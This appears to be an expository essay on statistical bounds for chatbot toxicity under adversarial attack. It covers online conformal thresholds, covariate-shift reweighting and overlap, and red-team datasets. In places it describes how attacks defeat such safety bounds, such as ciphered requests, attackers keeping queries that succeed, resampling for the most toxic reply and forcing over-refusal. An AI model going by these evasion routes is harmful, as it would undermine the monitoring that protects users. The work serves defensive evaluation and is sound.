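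The method can make this guarantee from so little because the guarantee is weak. A system could ignore the chatbot, set the threshold at 1 for nine of every ten responses and below 0 for the tenth, and still have a violation rate of exactly 10%. Updating the threshold also doesn't change the chatbot. When attacks start to succeed, the threshold rises to match the more toxic responses, and the company learns that its earlier bound was too low. To protect users, the company has to attach an action to the threshold, such as sending conversations to a human reviewer when the threshold gets too high.

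There is also no guarantee about the next attack. If the working level starts at 0.1, attackers could cause six violations in a row before the threshold rose above every possible score. A violation rate of 20% over 120 responses requires the working level to fall by only 0.24. The original paper has a result for shorter periods, but according to the follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), that result assumes that the size of the shift is known, that the data come from a particular kind of random process, and that nobody retrains the model along the way. The follow-up's method, DtACI, removes all three assumptions by adjusting the step size as it goes.

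The rate is also an average over all traffic, so if attacks are rare, every attack could result in a violation and the rate could still meet a 10% target. To control the rate among attacks, the company would have to recognise them and set a separate threshold for them.

### Whether similar past prompts help

The update fixes the long-run rate, so the similarity weights that Opoku and Banahene tested can only improve short-term behaviour or lower the thresholds. Their system, PromptShift-CRC, compares prompts by their embeddings and uses the most recent ones when it finds no similar ones.

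Their main toxicity test used 4,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They sorted the prompts by toxicity into four bands and fed the bands to the system one after another, in all 24 possible orders. The 90% quantile of the toxicity of GPT-2's continuations rose from 0.004 in the mildest band to 0.583 in the most toxic. The target violation rate was 10%.

| Method | Violations in the 150 responses after a change of band | Worst run of 120 responses |
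|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed at the start | 14.4% | 39.0% |
| Recent scores, no update | 11.4% | 29.7% |
| Update with a short memory | 10.0% | 20.7% |
| Update with a longer memory | 9.5% | 20.8% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 9.5% | 20.4% |
| DtACI | 9.7% | 21.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the update. PromptShift-CRC did slightly better than the simple update with a short memory, but so did using a longer memory without similarity weights. Among methods with equally low thresholds, PromptShift-CRC's advantage was 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.1 points.

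One reason is that the weights barely varied. A prompt from the most toxic band received only 1.03 times as much weight as one from another band. Opoku and Banahene therefore tried a much sharper measure of similarity, which cut the effective number of past prompts from 727 to 67 in the version that relied on similarity alone. They also tried streams in which each band recurred several times, so that the system had relevant scores to use. Neither change produced a consistent gain. On the recurring streams, DtACI, which does not use the prompts, beat the simple update by about 0.6 percentage points at equal thresholds.

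Distance from past prompts was not a useful warning sign either. Violations were 4.4 percentage points less common among the tenth of prompts farthest from past ones than among the rest. Opoku and Banahene suggest that embeddings group prompts mostly by topic, and that risk depends only weakly on topic. This is a reason for caution about inferring toxicity from a query's text, but it doesn't apply directly to importance weights, which come from a classifier trained to separate attacks from benign queries. The prompts were also fragments of web text in a prearranged order, not written by people reacting to the system.

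### Controlling the worst scores in sequence

A violation counts the same whether the response is slightly or extremely toxic. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* extends online updating to the average of the worst scores. Gibbs and Candès's update does not work for this average, because whether a response is included depends on the scores of all the others.

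The solution uses a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000. For any number c, the average of the worst 1 − β share of scores is at most

c + (average amount by which scores exceed c)/(1 − β),

with equality when c is the β quantile. The expression is an ordinary average over responses, so the system can control it one response at a time. It maintains a running guess for c, which it improves by an online learning algorithm, and a cut-off λ on a machine toxicity score, which filters responses as in the earlier method of Chen and colleagues. When the expression for the latest response is above the target, λ falls and the filter becomes stricter. When it is below the target, λ rises. Unlike the thresholds in the previous tests, this one changes what users see.

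For any sequence of T responses, the average of the worst scores exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √T. Methods that control an ordinary average typically have an error proportional to 1/T, which shrinks much faster. The constant is also large. At the settings of the toxicity experiment, the terms in the proof imply that the bound stays above twice the target until there have been tens of thousands of responses.

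The experiment did much better than that. It used Llama 3.2-3B on RealToxicityPrompts, with the same kind of stand-ins for human and machine scores as Chen and colleagues. The target was an average toxicity score of at most 0.1 for the worst 15% of responses. Three streams simulated steady conditions, a gradual rise in toxicity, and a rise with sudden jumps. This average settled near 0.1 in all three, but it fluctuated more in the two with rising toxicity, where the system lowered λ substantially.

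For comparison, the researchers chose a fixed cut-off from the first 1,000 responses. This cut-off kept the tail average well below the target in every stream, so it was safe but blocked more responses than necessary. The experiment therefore shows that the adaptive filter avoids excessive blocking, but not that it prevents harm that a fixed filter would allow.

The filter can always reach its target, because a response that it withholds counts as zero toxicity. Under a sustained attack, it may have to withhold many responses. If attackers and customers share one cut-off, attackers can make the chatbot refuse ordinary requests by provoking toxic responses often enough. The system also needs a trusted score for each response soon after generating it. A program like Detoxify can provide one, but people could not rate millions of responses a day.

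## Whether similar queries draw equally toxic responses in both sets

Reweighting benign scores is valid only if the chatbot's responses to a given query have the same distribution of toxicity scores whether an ordinary customer or an attacker sends it. In most applications of covariate shift, nobody can be sure that the corresponding assumption holds. For example, two patients with the same recorded symptoms may differ in something their doctors did not record, such as diet. If a diet that increases the risk of a disease is more common at one hospital, patients there will have the disease more often than patients with the same symptoms elsewhere.

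A chatbot cannot respond to anything outside its input. It generates a response from the text it receives, its own parameters and some random numbers, so the toxicity score has the form

score = h(x, u),

where x is the complete input, u stands for the random numbers, and h covers the model, the system prompt, the sampling settings and the scorer. As long as h stays the same and the random numbers do not depend on the sender, P(score ≤ t, given x) is the same in both sets. The assumption then holds by construction, and the company needs no evidence about attackers to support it.

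Zollo and colleagues state the assumption for language tasks in general, so they also require the ideal response to a query to be the same in both sets. Toxicity scores don't involve an ideal response, so the assumption is easier to defend for the chatbot than for their hospital example, where the score compares the model's summary of a note with a doctor's. Doctors at two hospitals may summarise the same note differently.

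### From complete queries to bins

The argument applies to complete queries, but the company reweights whole bins. Rejection sampling gives each bin its adversarial share, but the queries that represent the bin are still benign ones. For the result to be correct, the score has to be independent of the set, given the bin:

P(score ≤ t, given bin k and benign) = P(score ≤ t, given bin k and adversarial), for every bin k and score t.

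In the example with mild and hostile queries, 60% of responses to hostile benign queries score 0.01 or less, and the method applies the same 60% to hostile attacks. Suppose the true figure for hostile attacks is 30%. The share of all attack responses that score 0.01 or less is then 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 43%, but the method still gives 67%. From 2,000 surviving scores, the company would certify a share of at least 64% and conclude that the median is at most 0.01. Despite a stated confidence of 95%, it would reach this false conclusion almost every time it repeated the exercise.

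Collecting more unscored queries would not reveal the error, because hostile queries make up 20% of the benign set and 80% of the attacks whether the figure is 60% or 30%. The extra queries would only make the company more certain of the weights, and more benign scores would just bring the estimate closer to 67%.

Suppose hostile queries are either blunt insults or carefully crafted provocations, and each kind draws responses that are as toxic in one set as in the other. The assumption about complete queries can then hold exactly.

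| Kind of query | Benign set | Adversarial set | Weight | Responses scoring 0.01 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 95% |
| Blunt insult | 16% | 16% | 1 | 70% |
| Crafted provocation | 4% | 64% | 16 | 20% |

Merging the last two rows gives the original hostile group, with a weight of 4. In the benign set, four in five hostile queries are blunt insults, so 60% of the responses to hostile queries score low. Only 30% do in the attack set, because four in five hostile queries there are crafted provocations. With three bins instead of two, the method would correctly infer 43%.

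For a bin with average weight w_k, the error has a simple form:

adversarial share − benign share = covariance of w(x)/w_k and P(score ≤ t, given x),

where the covariance is over benign queries in the bin. A bin can therefore safely mix very different queries if they all have the same weight, or if they all draw equally toxic responses. It overstates the chatbot's safety when the queries that attackers favour are also the ones that draw more toxic responses.

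The published method sorts queries into bins by their estimated weight, which would solve the problem if the estimates were perfect. Queries that are all exactly four times as likely under attack as in benign use, for example, appear in the same proportions in both sets. But the classifier estimates the weights from an embedding, which compresses a text of any length into a few hundred numbers. If blunt and crafted provocations about the same subject have similar embeddings, the classifier gives them similar weights even if their true weights differ.

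The smoothness constant E is supposed to allow for differences within a bin. To cover this case, the interval for the hostile weight would have to run from 1 to 16. Even the worst-case method could then certify a share of only about 19%, which is valid but of little use. Using a tiny E, as in the red-team experiment, amounts to assuming that such differences hardly exist. Ai and Ren's allowance for changed scores would cover a fall from 60% to 30% only if the KL limit were at least 0.18, and at that limit the company could not certify a median of 0.01.

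Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion for their own certificates, which assume that weights are constant within each bin. If the weights vary within a bin, the guarantee has a bias that nobody can estimate from the inputs alone and that larger samples do not remove. They demonstrated this in a simulation that linked the weights to the error rate inside the bins. When the link was strong enough, the procedure issued false certificates, and its own statistics could not have revealed the problem. A version with the exact weights remained valid.

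Unscored text allows a partial check. The company can train a second classifier, with different features, to separate attacks from benign queries within one bin. In the example, a classifier that recognised crafted provocations would be right 80% of the time on equal numbers of hostile queries from each set, which would show that the bin is too coarse. But this would not show whether the difference affects toxicity, and a classifier that found no difference might have the wrong features.

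### Why attackers favour queries that work

Weights and toxicity are probably related within a bin, because attackers look for queries that succeed. If the classifier treats two queries alike but only one draws abuse from the chatbot, attackers will send that one again. If weights and toxicity were unrelated within a bin, the errors would be small.

Suppose red-teamers start with the same mix of hostile queries as customers, four blunt insults to every crafted provocation. They try each query on the chatbot and keep it only if the response scores above 0.01. When the company runs the remaining queries again, 50% of the responses are low-scoring, compared with 60% for the unfiltered mix. If the red-teamers keep only queries that pass the test three times in a row, the share falls to 29%. It falls because filtering leaves a larger proportion of dangerous queries in the bin, although no individual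 query has become more dangerous.

The error can also go the other way and make the bound too cautious. Developers train chatbots to refuse obvious attacks, so a crude red-team query may draw a polite refusal, while a customer's request in the same bin for a cruel joke gets the joke. The company cannot tell from the text which effect is larger.

### Differences that the recorded query does not show

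The argument from construction requires x to be everything the chatbot receives. If the company records only the latest message, "go on" is the same query whether it follows half a recipe or half a racist speech. The racist speech is more common among attacks, so the recorded query draws more toxic responses in the attack set. Recording the whole conversation, along with any stored memories or retrieved documents, restores the assumption, but longer inputs are harder to match with similar ones from the benign set.

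The function h also changes whenever the provider updates the model, and averages can miss this. Opoku and Banahene had two small models continue the same 4,000 prompts and scored each model's text with a different toxicity classifier. Similar shares of continuations scored above 0.5 (4.1% and 3.7%), but the correlation between the two scores for the same prompt was only 0.20. Some of that disagreement is due to chance, because they sampled only one continuation per prompt from each model.

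Some systems treat suspicious users differently, for example by sending their messages to a stricter model, so the same text gets different responses depending on the account. This probably makes attacks less successful and the bound more conservative, unless attackers know how to look like ordinary users.

Attackers may also send a query repeatedly and use only the most toxic response. Repeating the query does not change each response's distribution of scores, so a bound that counts every response equally remains valid, but it does not apply to the one the attacker selects. If each response has a 40% chance of scoring above 0.01, at least one of ten will do so 99.4% of the time.

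Detoxify receives only the response, so it scores a given response the same way whatever the query. Human raters who also read the query may judge a reply more harshly after a hateful question, but that effect depends on the text and is the same in both sets. The assumption fails if the raters' circumstances differ between the sets. For instance, people who read abuse all day may become lenient, while those who rated the benign set saw it only occasionally. The benign scores then predict how the benign set's raters would have scored the responses to attacks, not how a team that rates attacks all day would score them.

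The assumption can hold even when an automatic scorer makes errors, so those errors are a separate problem. Zollo and colleagues also list an accurate scoring function among their framework's requirements.

### A test with images

The assumption evidently failed in an experiment by Almeida and colleagues. They used DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles: photographs ("real"), clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick drawings. A classifier produced a set of possible labels for each image. The goal was to keep these sets small while leaving out the correct label at most 10% of the time, with 95% confidence. The labelled source data mixed all six styles, and each style in turn was the unlabelled target.

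Images have too many dimensions for reliable weights, so Almeida and colleagues computed the weights from the classifier's predicted probabilities for each label. This is valid if those probabilities capture everything in the image that is relevant to its correct label. Over 1,000 repetitions for each target, the error rate stayed within its limit for photographs and quick drawings but exceeded it for clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches. For those four, weighting and rejection sampling both brought the error rate closer to the limit than no correction did, but not below it.

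Almeida and colleagues conclude that the covariate shift assumption does not hold in this data. It probably does hold for complete images, since the source contains images of every target style and a given sketch shows the same object in either set. It more likely fails for the features. When a classifier gives an image a 70% probability of being a dog, it may be right more often for photographs than for infographics. Errors in the estimated weights could also have contributed.

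Reweighting controls the error rate on an aligned distribution, which has the target's features but keeps the source's relation between features and labels. With high probability, the error rate on the real target exceeds the limit by at most the total variation distance between the aligned distribution and the target. In the chatbot example, if all that matters is whether a score exceeds 0.01, this distance is 0.8 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.24, which equals the gap between 67% and 43%. The company would need attack scores to calculate the distance.

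The experiment also gives reason to doubt that grouping queries by the predicted toxicity of their responses would fix the problem. Accurate predictions would make differences in weight within a group harmless, but the company would have to learn to make those predictions from benign scores. They could then be wrong for attacks in the same way that the image classifier's probabilities were apparently wrong for infographics.

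Tighter methods also have less margin for error. Direct weighting gave smaller label sets than rejection sampling, and Almeida and colleagues warn that this efficiency can make violations worse when the assumption fails.

### Evidence from language models

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, tested reweighting on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many academic subjects. They set a threshold on one subject and used it to produce sets of possible answers on another, aiming to include the correct answer 90% of the time. A classifier estimated the weights from embeddings of the questions. They tried all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects on each of 16 open models.

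Without weights, every model's coverage fell well short of 90% on some pairs, and several models fell short on more than half. Weighting raised the median coverage for all 16 models and made shortfalls less common, but did not eliminate them. It helped most where the original shortfall was largest. Some of the improvement came from added caution, because the method assigns part of the total weight to an infinitely bad score. When Lin and colleagues reduced that part, coverage tended to fall short again on pairs of very different subjects. They did not compare the method with one that enlarged every set by the same amount.

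Their theory allows similar questions to have different scores in the two subjects. It subtracts a penalty from the 90%, equal to twice the average total variation distance between the score distributions of the weighted source questions and the target question. Subtracting this penalty is more honest than assuming the distance is zero, but the penalty can be very large, and the company could not calculate it without attack scores. In the chatbot example, again counting only whether a score exceeds 0.01, the penalty would be 70 percentage points. It would still be 22 points if hostile queries drew equally toxic responses in both sets, so that reweighting worked perfectly, because the formula also compares mild queries with hostile ones.

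Lin and colleagues add that the penalty is small if scores change smoothly across the embedding space and the weighted source questions lie close to the target. However, that result assumes that questions with the same embedding have the same distribution of scores in both sets, which is the point in dispute. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when scores change sharply between domains.

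*CoFact* (2026) limits how often a language model states false facts as the mix of prompts changes over time. It re-estimates the weights as prompts arrive. Its bound on the gap between the actual and intended rates of false statements approaches zero as the numbers of rounds and calibration samples increase. In tests on MedLFQA, WikiData and WildChat+, a new dataset of prompts from real users, *CoFact* consistently outperformed existing methods. The guarantee is for covariate shift, so the gap disappears only if similar prompts keep producing false statements at the same rate. In the chatbot example, better weights for the two groups would still give 67%.

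Both results are encouraging for a company whose ordinary customers change. They are weaker evidence about attacks, because nobody chose the MMLU subjects or user prompts for how well they worked against a particular model.

### Scoring a few attacks in each bin

The company can test the assumption directly by scoring some attacks from each bin and comparing the results with the benign scores in the same bin. Finding a large difference takes few scored attacks. Suppose the company scores 30 hostile attacks and treats 13 or fewer low-scoring responses as a warning. If the true share of low-scoring responses is 60%, as in the benign set, it gets a false warning 5% of the time, and if the share is 30%, it gets a warning 96% of the time. Testing five bins this way would take 150 scored attacks, and the company would need a stricter cut-off to keep false warnings rare overall. A cut-off of 11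 would still catch a fall to 30% in 84% of cases.

The company should compare the two sets at the score it wants to certify, because agreement at one quantile is weak evidence of agreement at another. Opoku and Banahene measured risk on MMLU as one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Across four broad subject categories, the median risk ranged from 0.097 to 0.551, but the 90% quantile ranged only from 0.955 to 0.980. Toxicity could instead have similar medians and very different tails.

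Small differences are much harder to rule out. In the example, the worst-case method certified a share of 62%, a certificate that becomes false if the share for hostile attacks falls from 60% to below 54%. Detecting a fall of that size 80% of the time would take about 380 scored hostile attacks. Scoring about 175 attacks directly would typically certify 62% at the same 90% confidence, with no assumption about benign queries. A few scores per bin can therefore expose a badly wrong bound, but a company that needs to confirm the assumption as precisely as its certificate requires would do better to use the attack scores alone.

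## Whether benign queries cover the attacks

Reweighting uses only the scores the company already has, so it works only if some benign queries resemble each attack. Suppose attackers write their requests in a cipher that no customer has ever used. These requests have positive probability q(x) in the adversarial set but zero probability p(x) in the benign set, so their importance weight q(x)/p(x) is infinite. Rejection sampling can only keep or discard benign queries, so its sample will never include a ciphered request, however many benign queries the company scores. Weighting every score also fails, because none of the scores comes from a ciphered request.

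Statisticians call the missing condition overlap, which means that every kind of query in the adversarial set must also occur in the benign set. A bound can still be useful when overlap is incomplete, because the company can assume that every attack it knows to be uncovered will succeed. If 67% of responses to the covered attacks score 0.01 or less, the median over all attacks is still at most 0.01 as long as no more than about 25% of attacks are uncovered. Keeping the same bound on the 99% quantile requires that no more than 1% of attacks be uncovered, even if no covered attack succeeds.

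### The cost of partial overlap

A kind of attack is usually present in the benign set but rare, so its weight is finite but large. A large weight is hard to estimate. It also reduces the number of benign queries that rejection sampling keeps, which is n/b out of n on average, where b is the largest weight.

A bin that holds 5% of benign queries and 60% of attacks has a weight of 12. With 16,000 queries of each kind, it contains about 800 benign queries and 9,600 attacks. Ordinary 95% limits are then 4.67% to 5.35% for its benign share and 59.2% to 60.8% for its adversarial share, which put the weight between 11.1 (59.2/5.35) and 13.0 (60.8/4.67). This interval is about 1.9 wide, but the correction of Zollo and colleagues requires a width below 1. If the limits have to hold for five bins at once, the width grows to about 2.5.

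The table shows the same calculation for other bins, again with ordinary 95% limits and 16,000 queries of each kind. The number kept is calculated by assuming that the bin has the largest weight and that the company knows it.

| Benign share | Adversarial share | Weight | Benign queries kept | Width of interval | Queries of each kind for a width of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 4 | 4,000 | 0.3 | 1,500 |
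| 5% | 60% | 12 | 1,333 | 1.9 | 60,000 |
| 2% | 90% | 45 | 356 | 10 | 1.7 million |
| 0.1% | 10% | 100 | 160 | 120 | 180 million |

The correction starts to be defined at a width of 1, but a bound on the median needs a width below one third. For the bin with a weight of 12, that takes about 530,000 queries of each kind. Halving a bin's benign share doubles its weight and makes the estimate of that weight less precise, so the company needs about eight times as many queries for the same width.

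The worst-case method from *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* works much better with an interval from 11.1 to 13.0, because it treats the uncertainty as roughly 8% either way. But every method is limited by how few relevant scores there are. In the second row, 800 benign queries stand in for 60% of all attacks, and in the last row only 16 stand in for a tenth of them.

One extreme bin also determines b for all the others. In the last row, only 160 of 16,000 queries are kept because of a bin that holds a thousandth of the benign set. The company could set that bin aside and assume that every attack in it succeeds. It would then keep far more of its scores, provided the other bins have modest weights, but the certified share would fall by ten percentage points. That may be acceptable for bounding a median, but it rules out any bound on the 95% quantile.

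### Choosing the bins and the smoothness constant

These calculations take the bins as given, but the company has to choose them, and its choice can hide a lack of overlap. Almeida and colleagues rejected the binned intervals because no theory guides that choice, and the appendix to *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* concedes that there is "no systematic way" to choose the number of bins K or the smoothness constant E. For K, the paper follows a convention of 10 to 20 bins from work on calibrating classifiers. It sets E to zero or close to it, because estimating E would have required estimating a density in 2,048 dimensions and integrating it over each bin.

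Bins that guarantee a small E exist in theory, but their number grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Zollo and colleagues used a text embedding with 768 dimensions, and cutting each dimension in half would give about 10²³¹ bins. Both groups binned by estimated weight instead.

The image experiments in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* used bins with equal numbers of source examples, such as 10 bins of 5,000. This caps a bin's average weight at K, the number of bins, because each bin holds 1/K of the benign queries and at most all of the attacks. The next table shows the effect with 36,000 queries of each kind, about as many as the red-team experiment had left after training its classifier. The widths are the largest that any set of attacks could produce under the published formula with δ_w = 0.05 and E = 0.

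| Equal bins | Largest average weight | Largest possible ε | Published correction, ε/(1 − ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.8 | undefined |

If the five bins Zollo and colleagues used were equal, then whatever the attacks looked like, the method was certain to find an ε below one third, so the correction was certain to be small enough to bound a median. The modest weights in their experiment are therefore weak evidence that HH covered the Red Team queries. With ten bins, the same data might have produced no bound.

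Such a bin can hide attacks that resemble no benign query. Suppose again that 20% of attacks are mild and 80% are hostile, but that the hostile ones include ciphered requests, which make up 30% of all attacks and always draw a toxic response. The classifier easily recognises the ciphered requests as attacks, so they go into the bin with the most hostile benign queries. That bin still has a weight of 4, and the method still infers that 67% of attack responses score 0.01 or less. The true share is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0 = 49%.

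The smoothness constant E should account for parts of a bin that benign queries don't cover. The benign density there is zero, so it differs from the bin's average by the bin's whole benign share, and E would have to be at least 0.2. A correct E would therefore make the upper limit on the weight infinite, and the method would give no bound, whereas with E = 0.00001 it gives a false one.

The company can expose some gaps by choosing bins that hold equal numbers of attacks rather than equal numbers of benign queries. If a bin with a fifth of the attacks contains only three of 16,000 benign queries, its weight is above 1,000, which makes the gap obvious. This works only if the classifier gives the uncovered attacks more extreme estimates than the covered ones.

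### Hostile queries in the benign set

The HH data, which served as the benign set in the red-team experiment, were not purely benign. They include harmless questions, such as what a honky tonk is, but the query about sabotaging a roller coaster resembles those in the Red Team data. Anthropic built HH to train assistants to be helpful and harmless. It collected the harmlessness part much as it collected the Red Team data, by having crowdworkers try to provoke harmful responses.

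This probably gave the experiment far better overlap than a company would have with its own customers' queries. Zollo and colleagues do not report how many of their 40,000 HH queries were hostile. If a quarter of them were hostile, along with nearly all the Red Team queries, each hostile HH query would have a weight of about 4, and rejection sampling would keep about 9,000 of 36,000 scores. If only 1% of a company's queries were hostile, the weight would be close to 100 and about 360 scores would remain.

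The hostile queries in the source also help explain why the naive bound was only 6% too low. They make the source's toxicity distribution closer to the target's, so there is less for any method to correct. Using only the helpfulness part of HH as the source would have been a harder and more realistic test, and would have required no new data.

A company can create overlap in the same way, by adding scored attacks to its benign set. If it combines 8,000 benign queries with 1,000 scored attacks from the target population, each attack is at least one-ninth as likely under the combined source as under the target, so no weight can exceed 9. But if the benign queries cover none of the attacks, rejection sampling keeps about 1,000 of the 9,000 scores, and these are the attacks the company just scored, to which it could have applied the DKW band directly. Reweighting helps only to the extent that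 ordinary customers' queries overlap with the attacks.

### Attacks on an image classifier

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* comes closest to a test without overlap between source and target. Its source was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and one of its targets was a set of adversarial versions of such photographs. The attack, projected gradient descent, changes each pixel value by at most 0.01 to mislead a particular classifier as much as possible. Ordinary photographs do not contain the resulting patterns, so the two sets hardly overlap at the pixel level.

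The researchers therefore compared images by learned features. They retrained the classifier with domain adaptation, which trains a network to label source images correctly and to make the features of source and target images hard to tell apart. The training used attacked images but not their labels. The original network misclassified 99.97% of the attacked images, and the adapted one 28.05%.

Each method then had to produce a set of possible labels for each attacked image, with 99.999% confidence that the sets would omit the correct label for at most 10% of such images. The results are averages over 100 trials, each with 20,000 labelled source images.

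| Method | Correct label omitted | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|
| No correction for the shift | 9.0% | 5.5 |
| Crude ceiling on the weights | 0% | 1,000 |
| Rejection sampling, weights straight from the classifier | 0% | 1,000 |
| Rejection sampling, weights re-estimated in bins | 7.4% | 7.8 |
| Worst-case weights within the binned intervals | 4.9% | 13.9 |

Two of the methods returned all 1,000 classes, which is always correct but useless. The researchers attribute the failure of rejection sampling to poorly calibrated weights. At this confidence level, the method must keep at least 110 images to rule out any label. From 20,000 images, it keeps fewer than that once the largest weight passes roughly 180. The crude ceiling fails when the largest weight reaches about 170. A single source image exceeds both limits if the classifier gives it a 0.5% probability of being from the source.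 Binning prevents this by averaging each weight over thousands of images.

An overconfident classifier can thus make overlap look worse than it is. In a simulation from the same paper, the source and target were normal distributions that differed in only one of 2,048 dimensions, and the true weight was never above 5. Rejection sampling with the true weights gave an error rate close to the limit, but with weights from a classifier it was far too conservative, and the error rate was almost zero.

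The binned intervals met the limit on the attacked images, but the uncorrected sets also met it and were smaller. Domain adaptation had apparently already removed most of the shift, and the attack was aimed at the original network rather than the adapted one. The second target, photographs with 13 kinds of artificial corruption, provides better evidence for the intervals. The uncorrected sets omitted the correct label 12.7% of the time on these photographs. The worst-case method reduced this to 6.1%, with an average of 35.8 labels per set.

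In the paper's tests on DomainNet, the source already included each target style, so overlap was not in question. The worst-case method met the 10% limit on average for all six styles. Its sets contained 6.1 of the 345 possible labels for quick drawings but 216.4 for infographics, which were hard for the classifier to label. With the crude ceiling, the sets contained every label for infographics and clip art.

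A chatbot company cannot copy the adaptation step directly. In the image experiments, adaptation changed the classifier under test and made it better at handling attacks. Adapting the embedding of queries would change only the weights, pushing them towards 1 and the shifted bound towards the naive bound, while the chatbot's responses stayed as toxic as before.

### What unscored attacks can reveal in principle

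The image results assumed that inputs with similar features are alike in the ways that matter. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), Ben-David and Urner asked in 2012 how far unlabelled target examples can replace labelled source examples without that assumption. They did assume covariate shift and a limit on the weights.

Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, restate the best-known negative result from this line of work. Let |X| be the number of possible inputs, s the number of labelled source examples and t the number of unlabelled target examples. No algorithm can reliably learn to label the target with an error of at most ε and a failure probability of at most δ if

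s + t < √( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) × |X| ) − 2.

Here ε is an error rate, not the width of a weight interval, and ε + δ must be below one half. The result holds even when overlap in the ordinary sense is very good, with every input at least half as likely in the source as in the target, so that no weight exceeds 2.

An example shows why this is not enough. Suppose that a random half of all possible queries draw toxic responses and that ordinary customers are equally likely to send any query. Attackers choose evenly from either the toxic half or the harmless half, so the queries in their half have a weight of 2 and the rest have a weight of 0. If similar queries need not draw similar responses, an unscored attack is informative only when it exactly matches a benign query that the company has scored, which almost never happens when the space of queries is large.

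The red-team experiment had about 79,000 queries in total. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem rules out success with that many examples if there are more than about 9 billion possible queries. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word sequences.

Pagnoni and colleagues reply that the theorem is less discouraging than its reputation suggests. It shows that some problems are hard, but random labels are hard to learn even without a shift. They think the relevant question is whether a shift makes a learnable problem unlearnable, and the theorem does not show whether it does. This is a good defence of learning under covariate shift, but it is less help to a company that wants a bound, because the difficulty in certification does come from the shift. The DKW band does not require anyone to predict which queries draw toxic responses, so it works on benign queries even with random labels.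 In the example, a few hundred scores are enough to estimate the toxic share for benign queries, while the toxic share for attacks could be 0% or 100%.

Dong and Liu (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that worst-case analyses put too much weight on hard but rare problems, so they average over a distribution of possible problems instead. They measure difficulty by how uncertain the target labels remain after a learner has seen both samples, and they prove that this uncertainty sets a lower limit on any learner's average error. Averaging is reasonable for hospitals or cameras, where nobody is trying to make the problem hard. It is harder to justify when attackers choose the queries, because they may look for the rare cases that an average gives little weight. A company would also have to specify the distribution of problems, and its guarantee would depend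 on that choice.

The theorem of Liu and colleagues concerns certification itself. A system must answer a required share of target queries while keeping its error rate below a limit, and the theorem sets both at one half. The certification procedure is given only an upper bound on the weights, which is at least 2, and may issue a false certificate with probability at most 1/8. For every combination of sample sizes, there is a case in which the system could safely answer 75% of queries, yet at least half the time the procedure fails to certify 50%. This holds whenever the system's available settings include two particular thresholds.

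In the older theorem, the set of inputs is finite, so a large enough sample includes all of them. Liu and colleagues place no limit on the set of inputs, so a harder case exists for every sample size, and the company can't solve the problem by collecting more text.

Their theorem does not cover quantiles of toxicity, but the example with random halves extends to them. Suppose that 10% of benign queries draw toxic responses and the ceiling on the weights is 4. Attackers might be sending a random quarter of all queries, or a quarter that includes every query that draws a toxic response. The text of the attacks looks the same in both cases, so a valid bound has to allow for a toxic share of 40%. The crude ceiling, 4 times 10%, gives the same figure without any attack text. Unscored attacks tighten this bound only if the company assumes that similar queries have similar weights or draw similar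 responses.

The second kind of assumption can give a strong guarantee by itself. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* includes one for a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses no target data and gives each new input the label of the most similar labelled one. If the weights are limited, the classifier's expected error on the target is at most twice the best achievable error, plus terms that depend on how smoothly the labels vary and on the dimension of the inputs.

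### Coarser features

If a company's benign queries cover the attacks poorly, it can describe queries in less detail. No customer query matches a ciphered request for a bomb recipe, but some probably match if the attack is described only as "a request for dangerous information". Merging groups of queries never raises the largest weight, because a merged group's weight is an average of the weights inside it. At the extreme, a description that treats all queries alike gives every query a weight of 1, so overlap is perfect and the shifted bound equals the naive one.

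Queries within a group must draw equally toxic responses in both sets, which is less likely when the groups are coarser. In the earlier example with blunt insults and crafted provocations, a single group for all hostile queries leaves 2,000 of 8,000 scores but gives the wrong answer, 67% instead of 43%. Separating the two kinds corrects the answer, but it raises the largest weight to 16 and leaves only 500 scores. With 8,000 queries of each kind, the interval for that weight is about 4 wide. The published correction is undefined at that width, so the company can compute a bound only with the single group, and that bound is false.

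## Whether collected attacks represent future ones

Directly scoring attacks avoids the coverage problem, but like reweighting, it assumes that the collected attacks are independent draws from the distribution of attacks the chatbot will face. Real attackers do not sample their queries from a red team's collection, so their attacks may follow a different distribution.

Zollo and colleagues concede that this condition may be hard to meet, but reply that it is unclear how anyone could give a useful bound if the target distribution can shift arbitrarily and no data from it exist. They are right, because if future attacks could be anything, they could all succeed, and the only valid upper bound on toxicity would be 1. A useful bound therefore needs some assumption about future attacks, but that doesn't make this particular assumption more plausible.

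### Who wrote the attacks

The 324 US crowdworkers who wrote the Red Team data were nearly all recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, according to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. Workers were asked to be creative, keep to one topic per attack and avoid obvious profanity. After each message, the worker saw two responses and picked the more harmful one.

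People who attack chatbots for their own reasons work differently from the crowdworkers. They have no reason to avoid profanity or to change the subject after an attack works. The crowdworkers' pay depended on how many conversations they finished, and some saved time by reusing a template with a word or two changed. By their own ratings, the crowdworkers succeeded about 35% of the time.

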